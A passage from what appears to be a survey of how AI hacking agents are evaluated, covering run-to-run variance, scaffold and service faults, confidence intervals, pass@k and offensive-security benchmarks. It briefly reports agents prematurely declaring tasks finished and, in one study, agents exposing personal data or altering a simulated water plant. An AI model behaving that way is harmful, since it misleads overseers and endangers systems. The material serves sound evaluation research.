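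In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote identical text for 93 tokens. It then planned to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it looked through a whole directory and succeeded.

Many early differences are probably harmless changes of wording, which the measure of first difference also counts. But success rates varied too, and the best and worst of ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points over the full 500 tasks, depending on the configuration. Individual tasks can change more often than this suggests, because a task that newly passes cancels out one that newly fails. Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread of scores for any combination of model and scaffold, and with one combination it cut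 the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who does this for repeatability may therefore test a weaker attacker.

A simple calculation shows how quickly small chances add up. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and chooses its favourite action 90% of the time at each. The chance that it follows its favourite path from beginning to end is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If an agent chooses its favourite action 90% of the time at each of 20 steps, about 12% of runs follow the favourite path throughout, and more than half have left it by the seventh step. If there is only one alternative at each step, the chance that two runs match throughout is $(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)^{20}$, or about 2%. An agent that chose its favourite action 99% of the time would follow the whole favourite path in 82% of runs.

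In practice, an agent's steps are not independent, and some departures from a path matter more than others. In the example network from the first section, an agent that scans machine B before A may still break into A and continue to Target, which is only a detour on the same route. Another agent that starts with B may find C and never return to A, which is a different route.

A measure of similarity has to allow for such detours. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes one called the Reasoning Similarity Score. It aligns the sequences of reasoning from repeated runs, even if one run took longer than another, and is close to 1 when they are similar. The survey treats a high score as proof of robust decisions, but an agent that made the same mistake in every run would also score high.

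### Changes and faults in the target

An attack can change its target. Happe and Cito give the examples of a failed attack that locks an account or crashes a server. If an agent in the example network guesses passwords until the account on A locks, it can no longer use the short route in that run, or in the next one unless the tester restores the network first.

Faults in the test environment can distort how consistent or capable a model appears. Seah and colleagues found an InterCode challenge whose instructions named a file incorrectly, which caused four of ten attempts to fail and made a model look less consistent than it was. In another challenge, the test machine could not reach a file that the agent needed to download. Both models failed all ten times, which made them look consistently incapable even though neither had a normal chance to solve the challenge.

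A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. These percentages don't show how many failures the faults caused, since an agent can see an error message, work around it and fail for another reason. Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would have solved many of these challenges anyway.

### Rules in the scaffold

The scaffold's limits and instructions can also turn a small difference into a different result. In *ARIA* (2026), a study of agents that test car screens and controls, one model ran six scenarios five times each. For each scenario, all the runs that reached a verdict agreed. Most of the variation came from runs that hit a limit on retries or steps and ended without a verdict. With higher limits, the model might have looked more consistent.

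But a run that ends at a limit would not necessarily have succeeded with a higher limit. On Cybench, a harder set of 40 hacking challenges, Model E used its full allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs. When Seah and colleagues doubled the allowance, the success rate barely changed. The model often repeated a plan that had already failed.

A scaffold can also make runs more alike. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) compares Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with CHECKMATE, which uses a classical planner to guide a language model. Each attempted every task three times. CHECKMATE succeeded on every attempt, while Claude Code succeeded all three times on 75% of the tasks. CHECKMATE's costs also varied less, with a standard deviation of 13% of the average cost, compared with 45% for Claude Code.

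Claude Code is less erratic than it may seem from its 75%, because an agent with a 91% chance of success in each run would succeed three times in a row on about 75% of tasks.

Even the layout of a prompt can affect results. Happe and Cito cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5's results varied by up to 40% depending on whether the same information came as plain text or in a structured format. If a developer updates the scaffold between two batches of runs, a change in prompt formatting could cause a difference in results.

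### Four hundred runs against one target

Much of this evidence comes from programming tasks or from only a few runs. Erdem's *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* reports far more runs. In March 2026, four models each attacked the same target 100 times. The target was a honeypot, a decoy system for studying attackers, with three deliberately weak services: a web application open to SQL injection, a remote-login service with an easily guessed password, and a file server that anyone could enter, which held a file of login details. All the models received the same prompt and had up to 25 steps.

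Erdem counted a run as a full success if the agent exploited all three services:

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Distinct strategies | Service most often attacked first | How the other runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | Web application (90 runs) | 8 gave up early, 7 reached the step limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | Web application (67 runs) | 39 cut short by service errors |
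| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | File server (82 runs) | 23 reached the step limit, 21 declared the work finished too soon |
| qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 69 | File server (63 runs) | 52 declared the work finished too soon, 20 gave up early, 3 reached the step limit |

With GPT-4o-mini, a single run of the agent was almost equally likely to succeed or fail. The models also failed in different ways. Gemini's early exits came after a first scan wrongly suggested that the machine was offline, because the machine did not respond to one kind of signal. Qwen typically broke into one or two services and then reported that it was done.

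The ranking depends on what counts as exploiting the file server. For a full success, the agent only had to list the files there. Gemini went on to read the login details in 2 of its 100 runs, compared with 60 for qwen, so it could have had at most two full successes if reading them had been required.

The choice of first service varied less between runs than the results did. The prompt listed the web application first, and Claude and Gemini followed that order, starting with the web application in nearly every run in which they exploited anything. Claude exploited nothing in 31 runs, and Gemini exploited nothing in 8. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually did not follow the listed order.

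This first choice affected what happened later. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini often found the login details on the file server early and tried them on the remote-login service. Qwen did this in 57 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49. Claude and Gemini never did this. By the time they reached the file server, they had already attacked the remote-login service by guessing passwords, so the login details were less useful to them.

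The point at which runs diverged also differed between models. Claude's successful runs took almost the same actions for the first nine steps and only spread out widely around step 13, when the agent was exploring the system it had broken into. GPT-4o-mini's runs had an entropy of 2.75 bits at step 4, equivalent to an even spread over about seven actions, and 4.56 bits at step 6, equivalent to about 24. The 20-step calculation assumes that an agent is equally likely to depart from its path at every step, which fits neither pattern.

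The model labelled each step, for example as reconnaissance or an attack on the web application, and Erdem counted each different sequence of labels as a strategy. Repeated labels seem to count, so two runs that attack the same services in the same order would be different strategies if one of them spent an extra step on reconnaissance. An agent can attack three services in only six orders, so GPT-4o-mini's 98 strategies are not 98 distinct routes in the ordinary sense.

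Longer runs have more places to differ, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 steps, compared with 16 for Gemini and 12 for qwen. To check whether the step limit had inflated GPT-4o-mini's count of different sequences, Erdem looked only at its 56 successful runs and found that each followed a different sequence. But 49 of those runs had also continued to the limit, so the check did not remove the effect of length.

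### Service errors that looked like refusals

The scaffold labelled 91 of the 1,135 requests to Claude as refusals, and an early draft of the study reported that Claude had refused in 42% of its runs. Erdem later checked the logs and found that all 91 contained the same message from Anthropic's servers, saying that they were overloaded. The messages arrived in about half a second, while Claude's real answers took two to five seconds. In one run, the first such message came after Claude had carried out four steps of the attack.

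The scaffold made the problem worse because it retried after some service errors but not after overload errors, and it ended the run if an overload message arrived at the third step or later. Claude's success rate at SQL injection fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. Without the logs, this drop could easily have looked like a change in the model's behaviour.

The errors also distort the comparison between models. Claude succeeded in all 58 runs without an error, but in only 3 of the 42 runs with one. Erdem nevertheless compares Claude's overall success rate of 61% with the other models' rates. That 61% measures how often the model, scaffold and service worked together that week. The 58 out of 58 is a better measure of what the model could do, although it may be slightly too high, because slower runs had more chances to hit an error and be excluded.

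The models did not all run at the same temperature either. Erdem intended to use 0.3 throughout, but the scaffold sent Anthropic no temperature setting, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. The higher temperature alone should have made Claude's runs more varied, yet Claude had the fewest distinct strategies (28), partly because 32 of the interrupted runs followed the same short sequence. The two errors affect the count in opposite directions, so it is a poor measure of how varied Claude's strategies are, and Erdem rightly leaves it out of the comparison.

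The models also differed in memory. Qwen could see the full record of its run, while the three cloud models could see only the opening instructions and about the last five exchanges. The study's abstract links the reuse of login details to longer memory, but GPT-4o-mini reused them in 49 runs despite having the same short memory as Claude and Gemini. The order in which the models attacked the services fits the results better, though only a new experiment with equal memory could settle whether order or memory explains the reuse.

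The scaffold also prompted the model to move to the next phase after three steps in a row on the same service, and gave a similar prompt when the model repeated itself. Otherwise, some agents might have stayed on one service until their steps ran out. The prompts therefore partly determined the measured paths and probably raised the success rates.

One attack tool also kept its results from earlier runs, and 398 of the 400 runs could use them. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and did not change the number of steps. Testers who measure speed or fix a flaw between runs would have to clear such saved results before each run.

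All four models were small or old by late 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents. But the set-up errors could occur with any model, and Erdem found some of them only by checking the scaffold's code and the full logs.

### Repeated runs with a newer agent

In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran a new autonomous version of PentestGPT with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent attacked three practice machines three times each and succeeded in all nine runs. It also succeeded in eight further runs with an added memory feature.

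The routes, costs and times still varied. On a machine called Bob, all six runs gained the same foothold but then reached full control in different ways. One completed the rest of the attack as a single task. Another tried one way of gaining higher privileges, which failed, and then succeeded with login details it had found. The three runs without the memory feature cost between $1.84 and $10.28. On the easiest machine, every run needed three planning decisions, but those without the memory feature took anywhere from 2.2 to 11.5 minutes.

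Such variation makes it difficult to judge an improvement. On a third machine, Tr0ll, the agent averaged 9.0 decisions without the memory feature and 6.3 with it. Lovelace and colleagues did not credit the feature, because it was meant to stop the agent from re-exploring places it had forgotten, and the agent had not done that in any run, with or without the feature. Given how much the runs on Bob had differed, they concluded that three runs with the feature and three without were too few to distinguish a real improvement from chance.

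Lovelace and colleagues also counted a run only if the target worked properly and the agent's own behaviour ended the run. This excluded runs stopped by crashes, network failures, usage limits or refusals by the provider, so Claude's 39 interrupted runs in Erdem's experiment would not have counted. It also excluded runs that reached a budget limit while the agent was still making progress. Excluding those runs is reasonable when testing whether an agent can reason its way through an attack, but it removes some slow runs that someone with a fixed budget would call failures. Lovelace and colleagues do not report how many runs they excluded.

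Failures can be just as consistent. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5 made three runs against Enigma, a machine that requires a longer attack. All three runs used up their 60 decisions without gaining a foothold. Each consisted almost entirely of surveying and testing, with 24 to 26 surveying tasks and 27 to 32 testing tasks. Two runs had no recorded exploitation attempts, and the third had four. The agent's habit of dividing the work into ever smaller checks mattered more here than chance.

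An older version of PentestGPT, with the open model Kimi K2.5, was less consistent between runs. It failed both of its runs on Tr0ll, completing 9 of 14 intermediate steps in one and 7 in the other. In the first it mistook the contents of a decoy file for a password, and in the second it misread a web address as a location in memory.

The newer agent's record does not prove that better models are generally more repeatable. Its model, scaffold and targets all differ from Erdem's. Claude may have seen published solutions to the three practice machines in training, which could make its runs more alike. The number of runs is also small. The agent succeeded in all six runs on Bob, including those with the memory feature, but an agent with an 80% success rate would do the same about a quarter of the time.

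## How many runs are needed, and what should be counted?

The newer PentestGPT succeeded in six out of six runs on the machine called Bob. That is a short series, but most published studies have used even fewer runs. In a separate review, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, looked at 19 papers describing 18 prototype attack agents. They list the number of runs per model for 14 of the prototypes. It ranges from one to ten, and 12 of the 14 used five or fewer. (Their text puts the top of the range at six, but their table includes a prototype with ten runs, and the average they give, 4.6, is correct only with that prototype included.)

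All the papers reported whether the agent completed each task, but only six of the prototypes' evaluations also tracked intermediate steps. About half stated when a run had to stop. The limits ranged from 15 to 60 steps, or from 10 minutes to 48 hours, so two studies with the same success rate may have allowed their agents very different numbers of steps or amounts of time.

The design of the target also determines what a success means. In an early experiment, Happe and colleagues used a practice machine with several flaws, and the models kept taking the same easy routes. The team later built a separate machine for each class of flaw. Separate machines show which techniques a model can carry out, but they give it no choice of route.

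### What a few runs can show

Suppose an agent completes a simulated attack in three of ten runs. The observed success rate is 30%, but the true rate, meaning the share of successes in a very long series of runs, could be quite different. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For success rates from small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which Erdem uses in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*

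If the true rate is $p$, the observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The 95% Wilson interval contains every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The calculation is easiest when an agent fails in all ten runs. Then $\hat{p} = 0$, and squaring both sides gives $p^2 \le 0.384\,p(1-p)$, so $p$ can be at most 0.384/1.384, or about 28%. For other results, solving the inequality gives

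$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With three successes in ten, this is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 9 of 30 | 30% | 17% to 48% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
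| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |

A simpler textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed success rate. After ten failures in ten runs, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that ten runs are enough to prove the agent can never succeed.

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs. Even if every run succeeds, it takes 35 runs for the lower end of the interval to pass 90%.

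Comparing two agents takes even more runs. Suppose one agent succeeds in eight of ten runs and another in four of ten. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, two equally good agents would show a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. The same applies when comparing one agent's results on defended and undefended copies of a network. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, which gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 75% versus 35%. For medium-sized gaps, Erdem recommends close to 100.

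The Wilson interval covers only chance variation, and it assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. In Erdem's experiment, Claude succeeded in 61 of 100 runs, which gives an interval of 51% to 70%. Counting only the 58 runs without a service error, all of which succeeded, gives an interval of 94% to 100%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the choice of which runs to count mattered far more here than the number of runs.

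### At least one success, or success every time

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. Its counterpart, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. If every run is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k$$

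If an agent succeeds in 30% of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$, while the chance that all five succeed is $0.3^5 \approx 0.2\%$. The same agent therefore looks dangerous by the first measure and almost useless by the second.

For a defender, pass@k is usually the more relevant figure, and it makes a short series of failures less reassuring. Ten failed runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%, and at that rate an attacker allowed five attempts would get in about 80% of the time. However, pass@k doesn't account for how one failure affects the next attempt. A failed attempt may alert the defender or lock an account, which lowers the chance that the next one succeeds, while an attacker who learns something from each failure might have a higher chance.

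A tester who uses an agent to check whether attack routes are open needs a high pass^k. If the agent succeeds only 30% of the time on an open route, a failed run might mean that the route has closed, or only that the agent missed it this time. A tester who wants to find as many flaws as possible can retry, just as an attacker can, and should look at pass@k.

Bjarnason and colleagues set out how to estimate both measures from a larger set of runs. If $c$ of $m$ runs at a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

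$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

These formulas give the share of all possible groups of $k$ recorded runs that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). With three successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 92% and pass^5 is zero, since three successes cannot fill a group of five. The difference from 83% and 0.2% shows that ten runs give little evidence about groups of five.

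Researchers average these estimates over all the tasks in a benchmark, and one average can be hard to interpret without the others. An agent that solves each task half the time has an average success rate of 50%, a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has 50% on all three.

Real agents fall between these extremes. One coding agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent therefore solved many tasks nearly always or nearly never, and retrying helped less than the simple formula predicts.

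*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows that a stable overall score can hide many tasks with mixed results. In five repeats with one model, the overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale. Yet of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. *AgentLens* describes the variation as concentrated in a small set of scenarios, but results were mixed on half of them.

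The sorting itself depends on the number of runs, since an agent can pass an uncertain task five times in a row by luck.

### Matching findings to known flaws

Success rates suit tasks with a single goal, but a real application may have dozens of flaws, and its owner wants to know about all of them. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) therefore score each flaw that an agent reports. They tested agents on three web applications in which experts had listed a total of 108 flaws. One application came from a capture-the-flag benchmark that normally awards a single point for retrieving the flag. The experts listed 20 flaws in it, so the normal scoring could give the same mark to an agent that found one flaw and an agent that found all 20.

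A language model compares each of an agent's reports with every flaw on the list. It may match a vague report to several flaws, or several reports to the same flaw. A program then makes as many pairs as possible, using each report and each flaw at most once. Suppose report 1 could refer to flaw X or flaw Y, and report 2 only to X. The program pairs report 1 with Y and report 2 with X, so the agent gets credit for both flaws. Pairing report 1 with X would have made report 2 look like a duplicate. This method prevents an agent from scoring twice for one flaw, but it also resolves ambiguous matches in the agent's favour.

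Conde and colleagues checked the matching on 50 reports that experts had already judged, half correct and half false. The model they chose misjudged about one of the 50 on average, which is a good result, but they chose it because it did well on these same reports.

From the pairs, they calculate several scores:

- Recall is the share of the known flaws that the agent found. It ignores false reports, and it counts a minor leak the same as a flaw that gives away the whole system.
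- Precision is the share of the agent's reports that are correct. An agent that reports a single flaw correctly and misses everything else has a precision of 100%.
- F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. A cautious agent and a noisy one can have the same F1.
- A severity score gives 50 points for a flaw in the most serious class and 3 for one in the least serious, so about 17 trivial findings equal one critical finding. Conde and colleagues say that other users may want different weights.

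None of these scores measures whether the agent could combine several flaws into an attack path. The autonomous agent in *Beyond Automation* that made 22 valid findings without reaching the internal network could have scored well on all of them.

The scores also depend on how complete the list is, since a real flaw that the experts missed counts as a false report. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review unmatched reports and add any real flaws to the list. But if an agent's developers often test it on the same applications, experts will review and add more of its discoveries, which could bias the list towards the flaws that this agent tends to find.

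This matters because five of the six authors work for Ethiack, a company that sells automated penetration testing. The paper does not rank the company's own agent, Hackian, but Ethiack's blog post *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* compares it with the same products and ranks it first, with an F1 score 12.28 percentage points above the runner-up. Ethiack's staff designed the scoring and helped choose the applications, so Hackian's lead needs independent confirmation. Others can check it because Conde and colleagues have published their list of flaws and their code.

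### Comparing agents after three runs each

Conde and colleagues tested nine combinations of agent and model, with three runs of each combination on each application. To compare two of them, they use Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two average scores by the uncertainty in that difference:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an agent's average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores across runs, and $n$ is the number of runs. The p-value, calculated from $t$, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good. Welch's version of the test doesn't assume that both agents' scores vary equally from run to run.

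They pair the test with Cohen's d, an effect size that divides the same difference by the typical standard deviation between runs. By convention, a d above 0.8 counts as large.

In one comparison of two agents that both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, PentAGI's F1 score was 12.35 percentage points higher than Strix's. Cohen's d was 2.17, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points between runs. With three runs per agent, the standard error of the difference is $5.7 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 4.65$ points, so $t$ is about 2.7. The p-value was 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Conde and colleagues argue that a real difference can easily go undetected with so few runs, and that the gap is worth taking seriously because d is large.

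A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two agents are equal, but the effect size $d$ adds little evidence when each agent has three runs. In that case $t$ is always about 1.22 times $d$, so the two numbers carry nearly the same information. If two agents were identical and their scores were normally distributed, $d$ would still be "large" (at least 0.8), in one direction or the other, about 38% of the time. Ethiack uses a stricter threshold of 1.0, which identical agents would pass about 29% of the time.

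A large d doesn't show that a difference matters in practice either. If two agents' scores hardly vary between runs, d can be very large even when the scores differ by only one point. An interval for the difference itself is easier to interpret. For PentAGI and Strix, it runs from about −1 to 25 points, so PentAGI may be far better than Strix or no better.

The F1 comparison also doesn't show how differently these agents behave. PentAGI's recall was 17 points higher than Strix's, but its precision was 26 points lower. With three runs each, both differences were significant at the usual threshold.

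Conde and colleagues also report 24 p-values, for four scores and six pairs of agents, without correcting for the number of comparisons. If no real differences existed, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce about one "significant" result in every 20 tests. Erdem made 37 comparisons and used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. One difference between Claude and qwen had a p-value of 0.009 before the correction and 0.052 after it. Conde and colleagues' smallest p-value is 0.0043, which becomes about 0.10 when multiplied by 24, so none of their differences would remain significant. The correction is stricter than necessary here because the four scores overlap, but it shows how tentative the ranking is.

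A rule of thumb gives the number of runs that each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $\delta$ when the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$:

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 5.7 points, detecting a five-point difference takes a little over 20 runs of each agent.

Bjarnason and colleagues made similar calculations for their 500 programming tasks. The overall score had a typical standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because chance differences on individual tasks largely cancelled out. Detecting a two-point improvement still required nine repeats of the whole benchmark, or 4,500 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement required 36 repeats.

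### Adding up discoveries across runs

Variation between runs makes agents harder to compare, but it can help a tester who wants to find more flaws. Suppose an application has 20 flaws. One agent finds the same ten in every run, and another has a 50% chance of finding each flaw in each run. Both find ten per run on average. After three runs, the first agent has still found ten, while the second has found about 17 or 18.

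Conde and colleagues measure cumulative recall by merging the reports from several runs, removing duplicates and scoring the result as if it came from one long test. This counts the flaws that at least one run found, so it is the same idea as pass@k with each flaw as a separate task.

Merging three runs nearly doubled the recall of Strix with Sonnet 4.6, and it remained fairly precise. PentAGI with the same model gained less recall, and its precision dropped sharply. On one of the applications, 75% of PentAGI's correct findings appeared in all three runs, according to Ethiack, so further runs added few new flaws. Its false reports varied more between runs, so they accumulated as runs were merged. On two of the three applications, PentAGI's merged F1 score was lower than its average for a single run.

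A cumulative score doesn't account for the work of checking the agent's reports. Someone has to investigate every false report, and three runs can produce up to three times as many as one. The score also doesn't measure how reliable a single run is, because a flaw found in one run of three counts the same as a flaw found in all three. A tester who plans to use the agent once needs the single-run score. A tester who repeats the test every month may care more about the cumulative score, though the application will probably have changed between tests.

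The scores of a single run can also depend on when the tester stops it. Conde and colleagues recorded when Claude Code reported each flaw. Correct findings arrived at a fairly steady pace on average, but in one run on one application, false reports accumulated in the second half as correct ones slowed down. A shorter time limit would have improved that run's precision while lowering its recall only slightly.

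### More runs or more targets

An agent can score higher because it is better, because the target is easier, or because it happens to suit that target. Ho tried to separate these effects in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a 2026 Stanford course project. Four models each made one 30-minute run against a business website and one against a simulated water-treatment plant. Ho scored how safely the models worked. Half the score depended on whether the target kept functioning during the test, and half on whether the agent avoided harm such as exposing personal data or making dangerous changes to the plant.

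| Model | Safety score, website | Safety score, water plant | Known flaws found, both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 of 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2 of 21 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 0.50 | 0.84 | 10 of 21 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.33 | 0.39 | 15 of 21 |

Ho treats the score $Y_{ms}$ of model $m$ on scenario $s$ as a sum:

$$Y_{ms} = \mu + M_m + S_s + (MS)_{ms}$$

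In this formula, $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ is how far the model generally scores above or below that average, and $S_s$ is how far the scenario raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction, $(MS)_{ms}$, is whatever remains. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini scored 0.34 lower on the website than on the water plant, while Gemini and Qwen scored the same on both. A scenario effect that was equal for all models could not produce this pattern, so the pattern counts as interaction.

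Ho estimates that 75.0% of the variance came from the models, 2.8% from the scenarios and 22.2% from the interaction between the two. Part of the models' share reflects how much each model did, since Gemini and Qwen scored well for safety while finding almost nothing. The percentages are also very uncertain because they come from only four models and two scenarios, and Ho warns against reading the scores as a ranking.

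Since each model attacked each target only once, the interaction between model and target also includes chance variation between runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini may be consistently careless with personal data on websites, or may just have had one careless run. Ho would have needed at least two runs of each model-target combination to tell.

Repeating runs on the same targets solves only part of the problem. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate an agent's average success rate over a large class of targets, and tests it on $T$ randomly chosen targets with $R$ runs on each. The variance of the estimate is

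$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{TR}$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the agent's true success rate from target to target, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the average variance between runs on one target. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

For example, let the agent's average success rate be 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points between targets. Then $\sigma_T^2$ is 0.09 and $\sigma_R^2$ is 0.16. A budget of 100 runs gives very different results depending on how the researcher divides it:

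| Targets | Runs on each | Standard error of the estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

A million runs on one target would still leave an error of 30 points. They would measure the agent's success rate on that target almost exactly, but they wouldn't show whether the target was typical.

Erdem's 400 runs have this limitation, and Erdem calls a study with several targets the most important next step. The models' tendency to attack the web application or the file server first might reverse on a machine where different services are weak. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also repeated a single programming task many times, with 52 runs of each combination it tested. This design works well for studying variation between runs but is poorly suited to finding out which agent is better at programming.

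One run on each of 100 targets gives the best estimate of the average, but it cannot show which targets the agent attacks reliably. A researcher who wants to know both has to compromise by running the agent several times on each of many targets.

Such tests are expensive, so Ethiack suggests choosing a smaller set of targets whose scores track those of the full set. Using its own past results for Hackian, it found a subset that cost about 40% as much and had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the full benchmark. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, and the match may be worse for other agents because Ethiack picked the subset that best fitted Hackian's results.

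The owner of a single network doesn't need results that generalize to other networks. Repeated runs against a faithful copy are the right test of how often a particular agent can break into it. But the results apply only to that agent, because a different model or scaffold might take a route that the first one never tried.

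## What do hacking challenges and exploit benchmarks measure?

Most published scores come from benchmarks rather than from tests of one owner's network. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many agents. The first tests of hacking skill were multiple-choice quizzes, according to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive hacking ability. Researchers then borrowed challenges from hacking competitions, and more recently they have built tests that resemble real attacks. Each design defines success differently, so two agents that score 60% on different kinds of test may have quite different abilities.

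### Flags and milestones

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four competitions, and a run succeeds if the agent retrieves the flag. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a pass@1 of 100% for both that model and Claude Opus 4.6, up from 89% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran only 35 of the challenges because of infrastructure constraints, and it no longer considers Cybench informative about leading models.

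When an agent fails, the missing flag doesn't show how close it came. AutoPenBench therefore also scores milestones, which are intermediate steps such as finding the target or breaking into it. Like PentestEval's separate scores for each stage, milestones help locate the point of failure. The newest AutoPenBench result is 54.5%, from a table of best scores in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026). The same table lists 55% for Cybench, far below what Anthropic's models have achieved, so the AutoPenBench figure is probably out of date too.

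AutoPenBench also gives agents a lot of help. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* that the benchmark's tasks often name the services on the target, hint at where to start or set out the path to follow. An agent may then pass a milestone because the prompt pointed to it.

### Reproducing known flaws

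CVE-Bench tests agents on web application flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known flaws. An agent succeeds if it achieves a stated attack goal, such as gaining access to files. The best score Zhuo and colleagues list is 12.5%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) called CVE-Bench saturated, meaning leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart, and OpenAI retired it.

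Luo and colleagues object that CVE-Bench gives the agent the target's address, the attack goal, and sometimes part of the method. A high score therefore reflects skill at carrying out an attack more than skill at finding one.

CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. In the version called Level 1, the agent receives the source code and a description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. *CyberGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time and that the work uncovered 34 previously unknown flaws. Scores have since risen quickly. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports 83.1% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and says that several companies now claim more than 90%. It adds that most published results are for Level 1, although CyberGym also has a harder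 version.

CyberGym generally counts a run as a success if the agent's input makes the program crash. A crash shows that the agent has reached the flaw, but an attacker usually wants control of the machine, which can take much more work. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark in a different direction with CyberGym-E2E, which covers the whole process from discovering a flaw to repairing it.

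Luo and colleagues built their own test, in which an agent succeeds if it gains enough control of a server to run commands on it. They took 30 known flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely and set up ten servers for each, 300 in all. Each server had one vulnerable service and either one or three services with no known flaws. The agent received only the server's address and some standard tools, including Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks. Across 19 models, success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Luo and colleagues attribute most of the strongest models' failures to inadequate tools or misuse of them, and few to poor reasoning.

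The agent in this test has to work out which service to attack, but each server has only one intended way in. The 69.3% result is also less precise than the number of servers makes it look, because a model that can exploit a flaw on one server can probably exploit it on most of the other nine with that flaw. If the 300 results were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 64% to 74%. If all ten servers for a flaw always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 30 results, and the interval would be 51% to 83%.

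### Grading how far an exploit gets

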